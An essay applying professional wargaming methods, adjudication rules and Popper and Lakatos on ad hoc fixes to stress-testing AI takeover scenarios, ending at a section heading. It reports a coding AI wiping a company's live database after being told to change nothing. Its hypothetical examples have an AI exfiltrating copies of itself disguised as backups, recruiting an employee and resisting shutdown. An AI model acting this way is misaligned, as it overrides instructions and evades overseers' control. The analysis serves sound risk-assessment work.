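# Stress-testing AI takeover scenarios with methods from professional wargaming

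## What is a wargame, and what could it test in an AI takeover scenario?

A wargame is a simulation of conflict in which the decisions of opposing human players change what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and look for weaknesses in plans, and businesses and emergency services use them too. An AI takeover scenario is a narrative in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Researchers and policy writers use such narratives to reason about a danger they cannot observe in advance. Both wargames and takeover scenarios depend on an account of how each side would act and respond to the other, and whoever controls that account can steer it, knowingly or not, towards the ending they expected.

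The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. Later games exposed errors in real plans. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain could help. Britain reworked its mobilisation plans as a result.

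### Games, exercises, simulations and forecasts

A wargame is a model or simulation of warfare that uses no real troops, and in which events affect the decisions of the players on each side and those decisions affect events in turn. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional games fail, takes this definition from *The Art of Wargaming* by Peter Perla, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses for more than thirty years. The most important part of the definition is the feedback between decisions and events.

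A tabletop exercise, which is a guided discussion of a prepared crisis, may lack that loop. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), covers a basic and an advanced form. In the basic form, the scenario stays fixed while a group talks through a list of problems. In the advanced form, participants receive pre-scripted messages that change the story, and the facilitator works their decisions into it as it unfolds. FEMA uses "game" for an event, usually between competing teams, that explores the consequences of players' decisions, but it allows those consequences to be scripted. The two categories therefore overlap, and an event's label is a poor guide to whether it has the loop. It is more useful to ask whether a different choice in the first hour could have led to a different situation in the third.

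According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame requires human decisions. If an automated system makes the decisions, the activity is computer-assisted analysis. By that rule, a thousand runs in which language models play every side would not be a wargame, though they could yield useful data. A computer simulation may determine outcomes inside a wargame, but the UK Ministry of Defence is firm that the simulation is not the game itself. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* makes the comparison that we learn very little about soccer from a very good model of how a ball moves.

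Wargames are also not predictive, as the British and NATO handbooks and CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook* (2024), from the French joint forces, all state. Players' choices and dice rolls vary between runs, so a single run shows only that an outcome is plausible. Wargames have sometimes anticipated real events. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that players there had played out the war with Japan in so many ways beforehand that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. That is evidence for playing many games, though even those games missed a tactic that none of the players had imagined. The UK Ministry of Defence also cites some evidence that role play forecasts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. Games may well provide some information about likelihood, but a single game is not enough to estimate a probability.

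### One turn of play

A wargame could be set at a company that uses AI agents to maintain its computer systems. Three players form Blue, the sponsor's side, and play the company's security staff and a government regulator. Two players in another room form Red, the opposing side, and play an AI system trying to get a working copy of itself onto a computer outside the company's control. The control staff, known as White, run the game. Each turn represents one day.

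White opens with an inject, an event that control staff introduce. In this case, a cloud provider reports an unexplained bill. Blue's players argue, then order an audit of the past month's network traffic, but they leave the agents running because a product launch is due. Red's players don't know about the audit and order the system to send itself out in small pieces, disguised as routine backups. White then adjudicates, turning the two orders into an outcome. Under rules both sides accepted beforehand, a disguised transfer escapes an audit on a five or a six, one chance in three. White rolls a two. Blue learns that the auditors have found odd backups, while Red learns only that the connection has gone dead. Both sides use what they have learned to plan the next day.

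Weuve and colleagues give control staff three jobs, and White did all three in this turn. White translated the players' orders into game terms and enforced the rules, assessed the combined result of the orders, and told each side what it could realistically know. If White had ignored the die and announced that the copy got out, that would have been an override, a decision to set aside the outcome of the agreed adjudication. White might have had a good reason, such as a gap in the rule, or might just have wanted to see what happens after an escape. A ruling log lets outsiders judge such decisions by recording each ruling and override with its reason, its author and the side it favoured.

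After play, the participants hold a quick debrief, or "hot wash", and staff then write an after-action report. FEMA's version covers strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. For the invented turn, the most valuable thing to record might be Blue's reason for leaving the agents running.

Organisations use colours differently. The British handbook uses white for diplomats and humanitarian bodies, whereas Weuve and colleagues follow the convention in which White means control. A red team is different from Red. It is an independent group whose task is to defeat a plan or argument, and it may never play in a game.

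### The parts of a game and of a threat model

Perla listed six parts that every wargame has and a seventh, analysis, that professional games usually need. Weuve and colleagues treat each part as a place where a game can fail. The list can also be used to read a threat model, which is an explicit account of the actors, capabilities, steps and failed defences through which a harm could come about. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, with examples from AI.

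| Part of a game | Its job in play | Counterpart in a written threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Fix what the sponsor wants to learn | The claim about risk that the account should support or undermine |
| Scenario | Gives the opening situation, goals and resources | The assumed starting point: which AI systems exist, who runs them, who oversees them |
| Database | Holds figures on forces and conditions | Evidence on AI capabilities, computing power, security and response times |
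| Models | Turn actions into effects | Assumed causal links, such as how fast a copied system could spread |
| Rules and procedures | Set the order of moves and the method of adjudication | The standard for deciding that a step succeeds or fails |
| Players | Make each side's decisions | The choices that the author assigns to the AI, its developers and governments |
| Analysis | Explains why players chose as they did and what followed | The argument from the steps to a conclusion |

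The rows for rules and players need particular care. A document can leave its rules unstated, and then readers cannot tell whether the AI's success at the fourth step was judged by the same standard as a human countermeasure's failure at the third. The players' row is the weaker match, because someone other than the designer normally makes the choices in a game.

A wargame can therefore test whether Blue would notice a warning, whether rival companies would share it, whether officials would accept the consequences of a shutdown, and whether Red could adapt if they did. It cannot test whether an AI system could break into a given network, because that capability is an assumption built into the game's database and models.

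Red is also difficult to play well. Weuve and colleagues warn against "mirror imaging", in which players assume the enemy thinks as they do, and against following the enemy's accepted doctrine too rigidly. An AI system has no such doctrine for players to consult, and its abilities may exceed theirs.

### Degrees of loss of control

A game also needs a definition of losing. Here that means loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

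Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the gap with a real incident in which a coding AI wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers this incident, but the other wording does not, because people easily regained control.

Their remedy is a scale with two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

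- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The wiped database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
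- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of these, eight Bounded and four Strict, described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

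These counts are a rough guide. The researchers used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart does not distinguish a severe but brief event from a milder, longer one. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to assign a cost to, which may inflate the Strict group. They did not cover human disempowerment, so it is unclear where the scale would place a takeover in which people survive but AI systems hold lasting power over them.

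Even so, the degrees are useful to a game designer, because Red's task is far easier if it only has to cause a damaging but recoverable crisis than if it must hold power permanently. A game that ends in a Bounded loss is not direct evidence for a claim about a Strict one.

### Threat model, scenario and probability

For Stix and colleagues, a "scenario" could be either a detailed narrative of the events leading to an outcome or an abstract but highly detailed argument about how an AI system could cause it. For testing, it helps to distinguish the abstract argument, which is a threat model, from a takeover scenario, which is one path through that model with specific dates, characters and decisions. A threat model might require only that an AI system obtain computing power its developers cannot monitor. In one scenario, it rents servers with stolen money; in another, it persuades an employee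 to help. Showing that the first scenario would fail does not rule out the second or the threat model.

Neither kind of text provides a probability estimate, a number for how likely an event is. Added detail tends to make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Suppose a scenario needs six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance of the whole chain is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26 per cent, and adding a seventh step cannot raise it. But many different chains might end in takeover, so the total risk can exceed the chance of any one of them. Whether a single scenario seems implausible or gripping is therefore only weak evidence about how likely takeover is.

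Stix and colleagues keep to this separation. They give no likelihood for any specific scenario. They argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but they base this on commercial and strategic pressure to deploy AI widely and on the difficulty of ruling out malfunctions. Their argument would therefore still hold if all 12 scenarios failed.

### One author in every seat

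Someone who writes a takeover scenario usually invents the AI's moves, the human response and the outcome, and so acts as player, opponent and referee at once. This is true of *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative from 2025, whatever outside advice its writers took. It is also true of a reassuring scenario, where the writer chooses the AI's escape attempt and then decides that it fails.

A careful, intelligent author can give the human side every countermeasure that comes to mind and still miss one that a worried engineer would try within the hour. In a 1987 essay on war games, the economist Thomas Schelling called it an impossibility theorem that a person, however rigorous the analysis, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". The blog Conversable Economist quotes the essay at length in *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). William McCarty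 Little of the US Navy, quoted by the UK Ministry of Defence, wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

A scenario's author still influences the game when other people play the other roles, because the sponsor sets the assumptions and control staff rule on results. The British handbook describes a game that FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would serve the company better. FMC's head disagreed and had the game repeated several times with different starting assumptions, giving way only when the answer stayed the same. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, control staff overruled the early success of Red, the opposing team.

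According to Weuve and colleagues, one symptom of a game with a pre-ordained outcome, intended or not, is that "playing to win" breaks the game. A wargame could check a takeover scenario for the same symptom. People who want to keep control would play the human side, people who want to take it would play the AI's side, and the organizers would count how often the author has to step in before the story can reach its written ending.

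## When is a change to a scenario a correction, and when is it an ad hoc fix?

Control staff are sometimes right to step in, because rules contain mistakes that somebody has to correct. But a correction can look much like an ad hoc fix, which is a change made after a bad result only to save the expected story, with no independent reason and no acknowledgment of its drawbacks. The best-known case in wargaming comes from Japan's games for the Midway operation in May 1942, and writers on the battle still disagree about whether the change was a correction or an ad hoc fix.

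### The Japanese game before Midway

From 1 to 4 May, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku gathered his senior commanders aboard the battleship Yamato to rehearse an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and acted as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, by curator Rob Doane, describes the game's most famous moment. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from the island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki overruled him and allowed only three hits, which kept Akagi afloat. Kaga was still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operations, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

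On 4 June, American aircraft surprised the real carriers and wrecked Akagi, Kaga and a third, Soryu, within minutes. The game is usually remembered as a warning that an overconfident officer erased. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully called the whole game "four days of scripted silliness". *H-006-1* (Cox, 2017), an overview of the battle by the director of the US Navy's history command, gives an even more damning version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, the umpire ruled the move "impossible", and the Japanese side got its lost ships back.

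Doane is not convinced by the moral. The bombers in the game flew from Midway, as did the B-17s that attacked the Japanese fleet in the real battle. Cox counts more than 320 bombs dropped on Japanese ships without a hit. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials*, a Japanese officer recalls four hits on Kaga from dive bombers and none from horizontal bombing. Aircraft flying level at high altitude could not hit a ship that was turning at speed, so both nine hits and three were far too many.

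This defence shows that Ugaki could have had a good reason, but not that he acted on it. Doane himself writes that Ugaki instead thought the Americans would not be so aggressive and that, if they were, the carriers could defend themselves. The weakness of level bombing also does not explain Kaga's return. *Original Japanese Gaming of Midway, Pt 3 Just Applying the Rules* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, argues that there is no evidence of anything beyond a standard application of the rules. But the post was written without access to the Japanese rules and relies on British naval rules of 1921 that may have influenced them. Bringing back a sunk ship is reasonable if the next game is a separate exercise, but it hides the most important result if the games were meant to show whether one fleet could carry out the whole campaign.

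The story also comes only from Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded Akagi's air group and attended all four days of the game. He described it in a book he co-wrote in 1951 for Japanese readers critical of their wartime leaders, and wrote that Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires". No records of the game survive. Fuchida was wrong about other things. He claimed that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the dive bombers struck, but according to official records, they were still in their hangars.

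Historians disagree about how far to distrust Fuchida. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, attacked his reliability. Martin Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, replied that Parshall had set out to "bury Fuchida" and that the resulting work was unsound. Norman Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, agreed with Bennett, but he was mainly concerned with what Fuchida had said about Pearl Harbor, so his agreement adds little support for the story of the dice. The number of retellings does not make the story more credible either, because, according to HistoryNet, two generations of American historians based their accounts of the Japanese navy at Midway on three sources, one of which was Fuchida's book.

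Japanese gaming did sometimes produce unwelcome results. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway 27 May 1942* (2009) describes a final round aboard the Yamato, ending on 25 May, that exposed a gap in the planned air searches. The carriers sailed two days later. Historians would have learned more from one line in a ruling log explaining why Ugaki changed nine hits to three than they have from seventy years of argument.

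### What makes a rescue ad hoc

Scientists face a similar choice when an experiment goes against a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper conceded that logic alone cannot stop anyone from saving a theory. Its defenders can add a new hypothesis, change the definition of a term, or question the experimenter's reliability or the theorist's competence. After a wargame, a disappointed sponsor can likewise add a fact to the scenario, redefine "sunk", blame the umpire or insist that a better player would have won. Popper quoted the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

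Popper's rule was that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory easier to test, meaning that more possible observations would count against it. They may change a definition, but must then examine the whole theory again as if it were new. He also allowed some harmless exceptions, such as attributing a measurement to error when nobody can repeat it. A misread die in a wargame would be a similar case.

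Popper's own example of a bad hypothesis shows how hard his rule is to apply. Physicists once expected the Earth's motion through the "ether", a supposed medium for light, to affect measurements of light's speed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect and did not find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that moving bodies shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide it. Popper said that this contraction had no testable consequences of its own. But the philosopher John Worrall notes that Adolf Grünbaum showed it could be tested separately, using an apparatus with arms of different lengths. A change may look ad hoc because nobody has yet worked out what else would follow from it.

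Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work and criticised it, thought that changes should not be judged one at a time. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he imagines a physicist who finds a planet straying from the path that Newton's laws predict. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it. A bigger telescope finds nothing, so he suggests that a dust cloud is in the way. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments, and a second satellite finds no field. Each suggestion satisfies Popper's rule because it gives astronomers something new to look for, but the run of failures should worry them.

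Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, therefore assessed a series of theories together. The series is progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and at least some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, described his favourite success: Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, and it came back 72 years later. He said theories in a degenerating series are "fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts". Lakatos set no deadline for success, because he thought a young research programme might need decades. He also saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a failing programme if its record stayed public.

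A clash between a theory and a result does not show which of them is wrong. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) gives the example of William Prout, who held that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. Chemists had wrongly assumed that their purified chlorine was uniform, but it was a mixture of atoms with different weights. Lakatos advised trying to replace each of the conflicting ideas and keeping the change that led to the greatest number of new, confirmed facts.

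If Fuchida's account is right, Ugaki faced such a clash. Either the table that turned dice rolls into bomb hits was wrong, or the plan was wrong to treat the carriers as safe. If the table was wrong, one would expect level bombers to miss moving ships, and if the plan was wrong, one would expect that air attack could destroy the carriers. Both predictions came true when the B-17s missed and dive bombers destroyed the carriers. The table and the plan both needed correcting, but Ugaki corrected only the table, whose results threatened the plan.

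### Five tests for a change

Popper and Lakatos were writing about theories of nature. Their ideas need some adapting for wargames, where the two sides and the sponsor have a stake in the outcome. Five questions seem to be enough to tell a correction from an ad hoc fix in most cases.

In the previous section's invented game, the AI system disguised a copy of itself as backups. The copy needed a roll of five or six to get past Blue's audit, and White rolled a two. Suppose a member of the control staff now wants to let the copy escape anyway, and offers one of two explanations.

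| Test | "Encryption hid the contents of the backups" | "The AI had foreseen the audit" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule set before the result? | No, White noticed the gap after the roll | No |
| Is there independent evidence for it? | Yes, the backup provider's manual describes the encryption | No, Red's players did not know about the audit |
| Would White apply it to the other side? | Yes, Red cannot read Blue's encrypted files either | No, Blue gets no foresight of Red's moves |
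| Does it yield a new checkable claim? | Yes, auditors with the same system should miss a planted test file | No, any audit result would fit |
| Does White admit its cost in probability? | Yes, the story now requires a company that uses this encryption | No, the story keeps its old odds |

The test of timing comes from Popper, who wrote, in a line Lakatos quotes, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Anyone who has seen the result knows which new rule would reverse it. But no rulebook covers everything, and the encryption explanation passes every test except this one. A late change should therefore be allowed, but held to a higher standard on the other tests.

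Independent evidence has to come from outside the game, and it should have been just as convincing if the die had shown a five. The manual meets that standard, but a feeling that such a capable AI "would surely have got out" does not, because the game was supposed to test that claim.

The test of equal treatment matters because a wargame is a contest. If Ugaki doubted that level bombers could hit moving ships, the same doubt should have counted against Japanese level bombers. Such asymmetries are easier to notice when players have a stake in each side. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion says that games at the US Naval War College in Newport were always two-sided, whereas the Japanese, before Midway, played through their own operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong.

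Popper and Lakatos both wanted a change that rescues a theory to add a new claim that can be checked. For a wargame, the check might be a technical experiment, a search of past incidents or another game with different players. The last test, on probability, guards against the tendency to find a scenario more likely because it has more detail.

Counting how many tests a change passes would be misleading. A change with neither independent evidence nor a checkable claim is an ad hoc fix, even if White applies it fairly. A change with good evidence but no stated cost needs only an honest estimate of that cost. If the staff cannot agree, they can play both versions, as the head of FMC did when the merger game was repeated under different assumptions.

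By these tests, the cut from nine hits to three may have been a correction, though no record of the reason survives. Kaga's return is harder to defend, because doubts about level bombing don't justify bringing back a ship that had sunk even with the reduced number of hits. Control staff in Millennium Challenge 2002 also restored losses that the opposing side had inflicted.

The same tests apply to reassuring scenarios. Suppose White rolls a six, the copy gets out, and a writer whose scenario has humans staying in control adds an engineer who happens to check the right server that night. That addition is also an ad hoc fix unless the writer has evidence that engineers make such checks and allows for the nights when they don't.

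### Added routes and added assumptions

Each uncertain step that a scenario requires makes it less probable. Suppose a takeover scenario has five steps. An AI system begins to seek power, copies itself out of its developer's network, obtains money and computers, survives attempts to shut it down, and turns its position into lasting control. If the author gives each step a 0.7 chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7^5, or about 0.17.

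A critic shows that the developer monitors its network closely, and persuades the author that the copy has only a 0.2 chance of getting out. The other four steps still have a combined probability of about 0.24, so the probability of the whole scenario falls to 0.24 × 0.2, or roughly 0.05. The author can respond in two very different ways.

One response is to add another route. If the network transfer fails, the system might persuade an employee to carry the copy out, which the author estimates would work 30 per cent of the time. The step's probability of success is now 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44, and the total probability rises to 0.11.

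The alternative is to add an assumption, such as that the attempt takes place while the monitoring team is on holiday. The step might then have its original 0.7 chance of succeeding. But if the team is away only a tenth of the time, the chance that it is away and the copy gets out is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07.

| Version of the scenario | Chance that the copy gets out | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
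| Original | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| After the critic's objection | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| With the employee as another route | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| With the holiday as a requirement | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Adding a route to the story can raise the total probability because it adds an "or", but adding an assumption cannot, because it adds an "and". The critic's 0.2 covered both good and bad days, including the holiday. An author who adds the holiday and goes back to 0.17 has therefore assumed a lucky day without accounting for how likely it is. New evidence, such as a finding that the team is away every weekend, would be a reason to revise the 0.2 itself.

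The figure of 0.11 also depends on what the 30 per cent refers to. Here the employee replaces only the failed step, and the other four still have to happen. If the author had found a separate path that led to takeover in 30 per cent of the cases where the first chain failed, the total would be about 0.33. The author would have to support that much stronger claim with a new list of steps.

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of stages can lead to a well-known error. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes him as saying that the main mistake is to multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional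 ones. Each estimate should assume that every earlier stage has already happened.

The point also applies to the critic's objection. If the copy gets past close monitoring, the system is probably more capable, or the defenders weaker, than the author supposed. Suppose each of the three later steps then has a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.7. The total after the objection becomes about 0.09, nearly double the first answer. Success at a harder step should change the later estimates more.

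### When the defence of many routes holds

People who worry about AI takeover often reply to criticism of a particular scenario that takeover could happen in many other ways. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, such as the one in Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, disaster occurs only if several conditions all hold. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Nate Soares argued for the disjunctive view in his 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. The forum entry notes that both models are simplifications and that real disasters can mix the two.

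Midway shows why the defence is worth considering. Ugaki had grounds to think that level bombers would fail, but the carriers were still in danger from dive bombers, which could produce the same result. Similarly, a good objection to one takeover scenario may do little to weaken the broader threat model.

The defence is weaker when the routes share a difficult step. Even if an author added enough ways to get a copy out of the network to make escape certain, the total probability in the example would not exceed 0.24, because the other four steps remain. More ways of escaping also do not answer a critic who objects that people could shut the system down afterwards.

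The failure of one route can also make another more likely to fail. A failed network transfer might alert the company, which then warns its staff about strange requests. If that cuts the employee's chance of helping from 30 per cent to 10, the total is 0.07 rather than 0.11. An estimate for a backup route has to take into account what would change after the first attempt failed.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, another EA Forum post, points out that slight overestimates, added up over a long list of routes, can also make almost anything look likely. Suppose ten routes each have a 1 per cent chance, but a scenario's author gives each 5 per cent, which still sounds modest. The total is then 50 per cent, when the right answer is at most 10. According to the post, people rarely do this sum openly. More often they just say that the case is disjunctive and leave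 the overestimate implicit.

The defence therefore holds if the author can describe the other routes in enough detail for a critic to attack them, the routes avoid the step that failed, and the estimates account for earlier failures. Losing a route should also lower the total estimate, at least a little. If critics defeat one route after another and the estimate never changes, the series has become what Lakatos called degenerating, even if each new route is possible. There is a wider dispute about whether takeover stories as a class are unfalsifiable, but an author can avoid the charge by writing down in advance which failures would lower the estimate, and by how much.

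In a wargame, much of this happens through play. When the network transfer fails, Red's players can try to use the employee on the next turn, under rules both sides have already accepted, while Blue's players respond to what they have learned. Red has then found another route without White having to rescue it.

Schelling remarked that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. This is a fair reason to reserve some probability for takeover routes nobody has thought of, particularly if the AI system is more capable than the people imagining it. But the author should set that probability before the criticism starts, because if it grows each time a route is defeated, it can offset any result. Defenders will also think of things nobody has listed, and the estimate should allow for those too.

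## How do adjudication rules decide what happens, and where can bias enter?

Ugaki's cut from nine hits to three in the Midway wargame stands out because an umpire had already announced a result. Much of a referee's influence comes earlier and is harder to detect. Whoever writes the table that turns dice rolls into outcomes, picks the experts or decides which arguments count can make one ending likely before any result is announced. Adjudication methods differ mainly in how many of these choices they settle before play begins and how many they leave to judgement during the game.

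### Rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication

Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame of the 1820s, used rigid adjudication, in which tables and dice determined the losses when, for example, a cannon fired on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow for real operations. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of AI systems as referees, opens with this history. Both approaches are still used, and the US Naval War College's handbook, which Epstein quotes, defines them and a compromise between them.

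Under rigid adjudication, results follow from "predetermined rules, data, and procedures". Players can work out the odds before they move, and an umpire who dislikes a result cannot change it without breaking a rule. Whoever writes the outcome table still uses judgement, as does the umpire when deciding which row fits a move. The method fails when players try something the table's author never considered.

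A rigid rule can also be biased. In the first section's invented game, a disguised transfer escaped an audit on a die roll of five or six, a one-in-three chance. Both sides had accepted that rule, but somebody had to choose those odds, and playing the game gives no evidence that they are right. If they are wrong, every replay repeats the error, so averaging the results of many games would not remove it.

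The exercise that Epstein studied has a tilt of this kind, even though no referee exercised any judgement. Players stated the odds that their own moves would succeed. The rulebook turned those odds into a target for a die roll, then adjusted the roll for the number of arguments the player had listed on each side and for the player's resources. The adjustments raised the average chance of success from the stated 58.5 per cent to 74.3 per cent.

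Free adjudication relies on the referees' "professional judgment and experience". It settles little in advance beyond who the referees are and when they rule. A good umpire can handle a move nobody foresaw, and can do it quickly. But players cannot check a standard that exists only in the umpire's head, and the umpire may not apply it in the same way on Thursday as on Monday. (Free play is a separate matter. It means that each side may choose any move open to it and either side can win, and a game can have free play under rigid rules.)

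Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise in which a table or model produces a result and the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule it. This lets staff correct an absurd result without giving up the table. Bias can enter through the pattern of exceptions, because a lead adjudicator who steps in only when the sponsor's plan is in trouble may still be able to defend each change. Overrides as large as those in Millennium Challenge 2002 attract attention, but a dozen small adjustments may go unnoticed unless staff record in a ruling log which side each one favoured.

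Craig Koerner described a semi-rigid system at a 2022 Naval War College forum on adjudication. His programme, Halsey Alfa, has student officers play repeated games of naval war in the Pacific. Both sides can see the tables, which draw on real operations, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and a book of combat results from earlier Halsey games. The book makes the rulings more consistent, but it could also pass an early mistake from one class of students to the next.

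The Naval War College's handbook also separates closed adjudication, in which the staff rule without the players, from open adjudication, in which the players are present. Players who are present can point out a factual mistake before it affects the game. They can also lobby for a better result, and they may learn things about the other side's plans that their characters could not know.

None of these methods makes the referee neutral. Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work on wargame adjudication Epstein draws on, calls adjudicators the "dominant players" in a game because they control the reality everyone else sees. He recommends analysing their behaviour in the same way as the players'.

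### Disagreement among experts

*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the talks from a 2022 online forum attended by about forty people. Several of the talks dealt with what happens when a game relies on experts.

Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's wargaming department, described one large game in which players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The expert adjudicators had to turn these into a coherent account of events. When a game has two moves a day, they get about two hours for each ruling period, and sorting the orders into sequence can take a third of that time. The players, who are also experts, then receive a situation report, criticize it in detail, and often conclude that the adjudicators do not know what they are doing. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (SME stands for subject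 matter expert).

Pellegrino thought the disputes were understandable. Experts also follow rules, but they build them from personal experience, and two experts may have had very different careers. They also have little experience of the war they are trying to judge. He doubted that anyone could tell him "how to repel 20 bombers from sea". The difficulty is at least as great for a panel ruling on an AI takeover. Its members may know a lot about network security or about how AI systems behave in tests, but nobody has watched a capable system try to hold power against determined opposition.

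Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the Center for Naval Analyses, was more optimistic. He argued that experts who debate an outcome will eventually compromise on something plausible, and that having more experts with more knowledge justifies more confidence in the result. He thought this approach was more robust than relying only on dice, but acknowledged that Pellegrino's talk might cast doubt on his claim. Experts can agree on an outcome and still be wrong, particularly if they all trained in the same place or read the same reports.

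Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School warned that when an adjudication panel seeks consensus, the "loudest voice in the room" can dominate unless a strong facilitator prevents it. A panel that cannot agree may also use up the time the game needs, so he advised rehearsing the panel along with the rest of the game. He also saw drawbacks in the alternatives to a panel. Dice remove ambiguity but can strike players as inappropriately random. Tables seem less random but soon need "rule lawyers" to explain them, and spreadsheets give an appearance of precision.

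To limit the influence of the loudest person, the wargame designer Tom Mouat has everyone write down an estimate independently and reveal it at the same time. In a group of fewer than about twenty, the staff use the median as the ruling, because it limits the effect of extreme answers, and record the spread. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an audit will miss a hidden copy of an AI system at 20, 30, 35, 40 and 90 per cent. The median is 35, while the average is 43, higher mostly because of the one estimate of 90. The staff should still log the 90, because that person may know about a weakness in the audit that the others have overlooked.

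Experts can also rule on things that they should leave to the players. The forum's keynote speaker, the political scientist Reid Pauly, had studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and other elite players seldom chose to use nuclear weapons. In one exception, the Soviet team had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, and the strike went ahead in the game without the team getting the chance to issue the order. The players said afterwards that they had planned the strike "because they could not think of anything else" and might have decided differently with more time. A forum participant said it was "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order" and suggested that control staff should have asked the players whether they still wanted to go ahead.

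The mistake there was to adjudicate a choice as though it were a consequence. The referee should decide whether a missile reaches its target, but the player in the leader's role should decide whether to fire it. In an exercise about AI, the control staff might rule that a regulator hesitates for two days before ordering a shutdown. If nobody is playing the regulator, the control staff have made one of the most important human decisions in the game, and they should record it as an assumption.

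Several speakers cared less about accurate rulings than an outsider might expect. Pellegrino said that anyone focused on the output of adjudication instead of the players' decisions was watching the wrong thing. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that in most cases wargamers "don't need more precision to have better wargames". This view makes sense when the aim is to see how people reason under pressure, since a plausible event is enough to prompt that, but it does not help someone who wants to cite a game's ending as evidence.

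According to Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, how detailed adjudication needs to be depends on the game's purpose. A game meant to generate observations needs only plausible outcomes, but one meant to produce a firm recommendation needs detailed adjudication and has to be small. The laboratory rarely runs games of the second kind. By that standard, an exercise that shows officials what a loss of control might feel like may still be far too rough to establish that one would happen.

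### The matrix game

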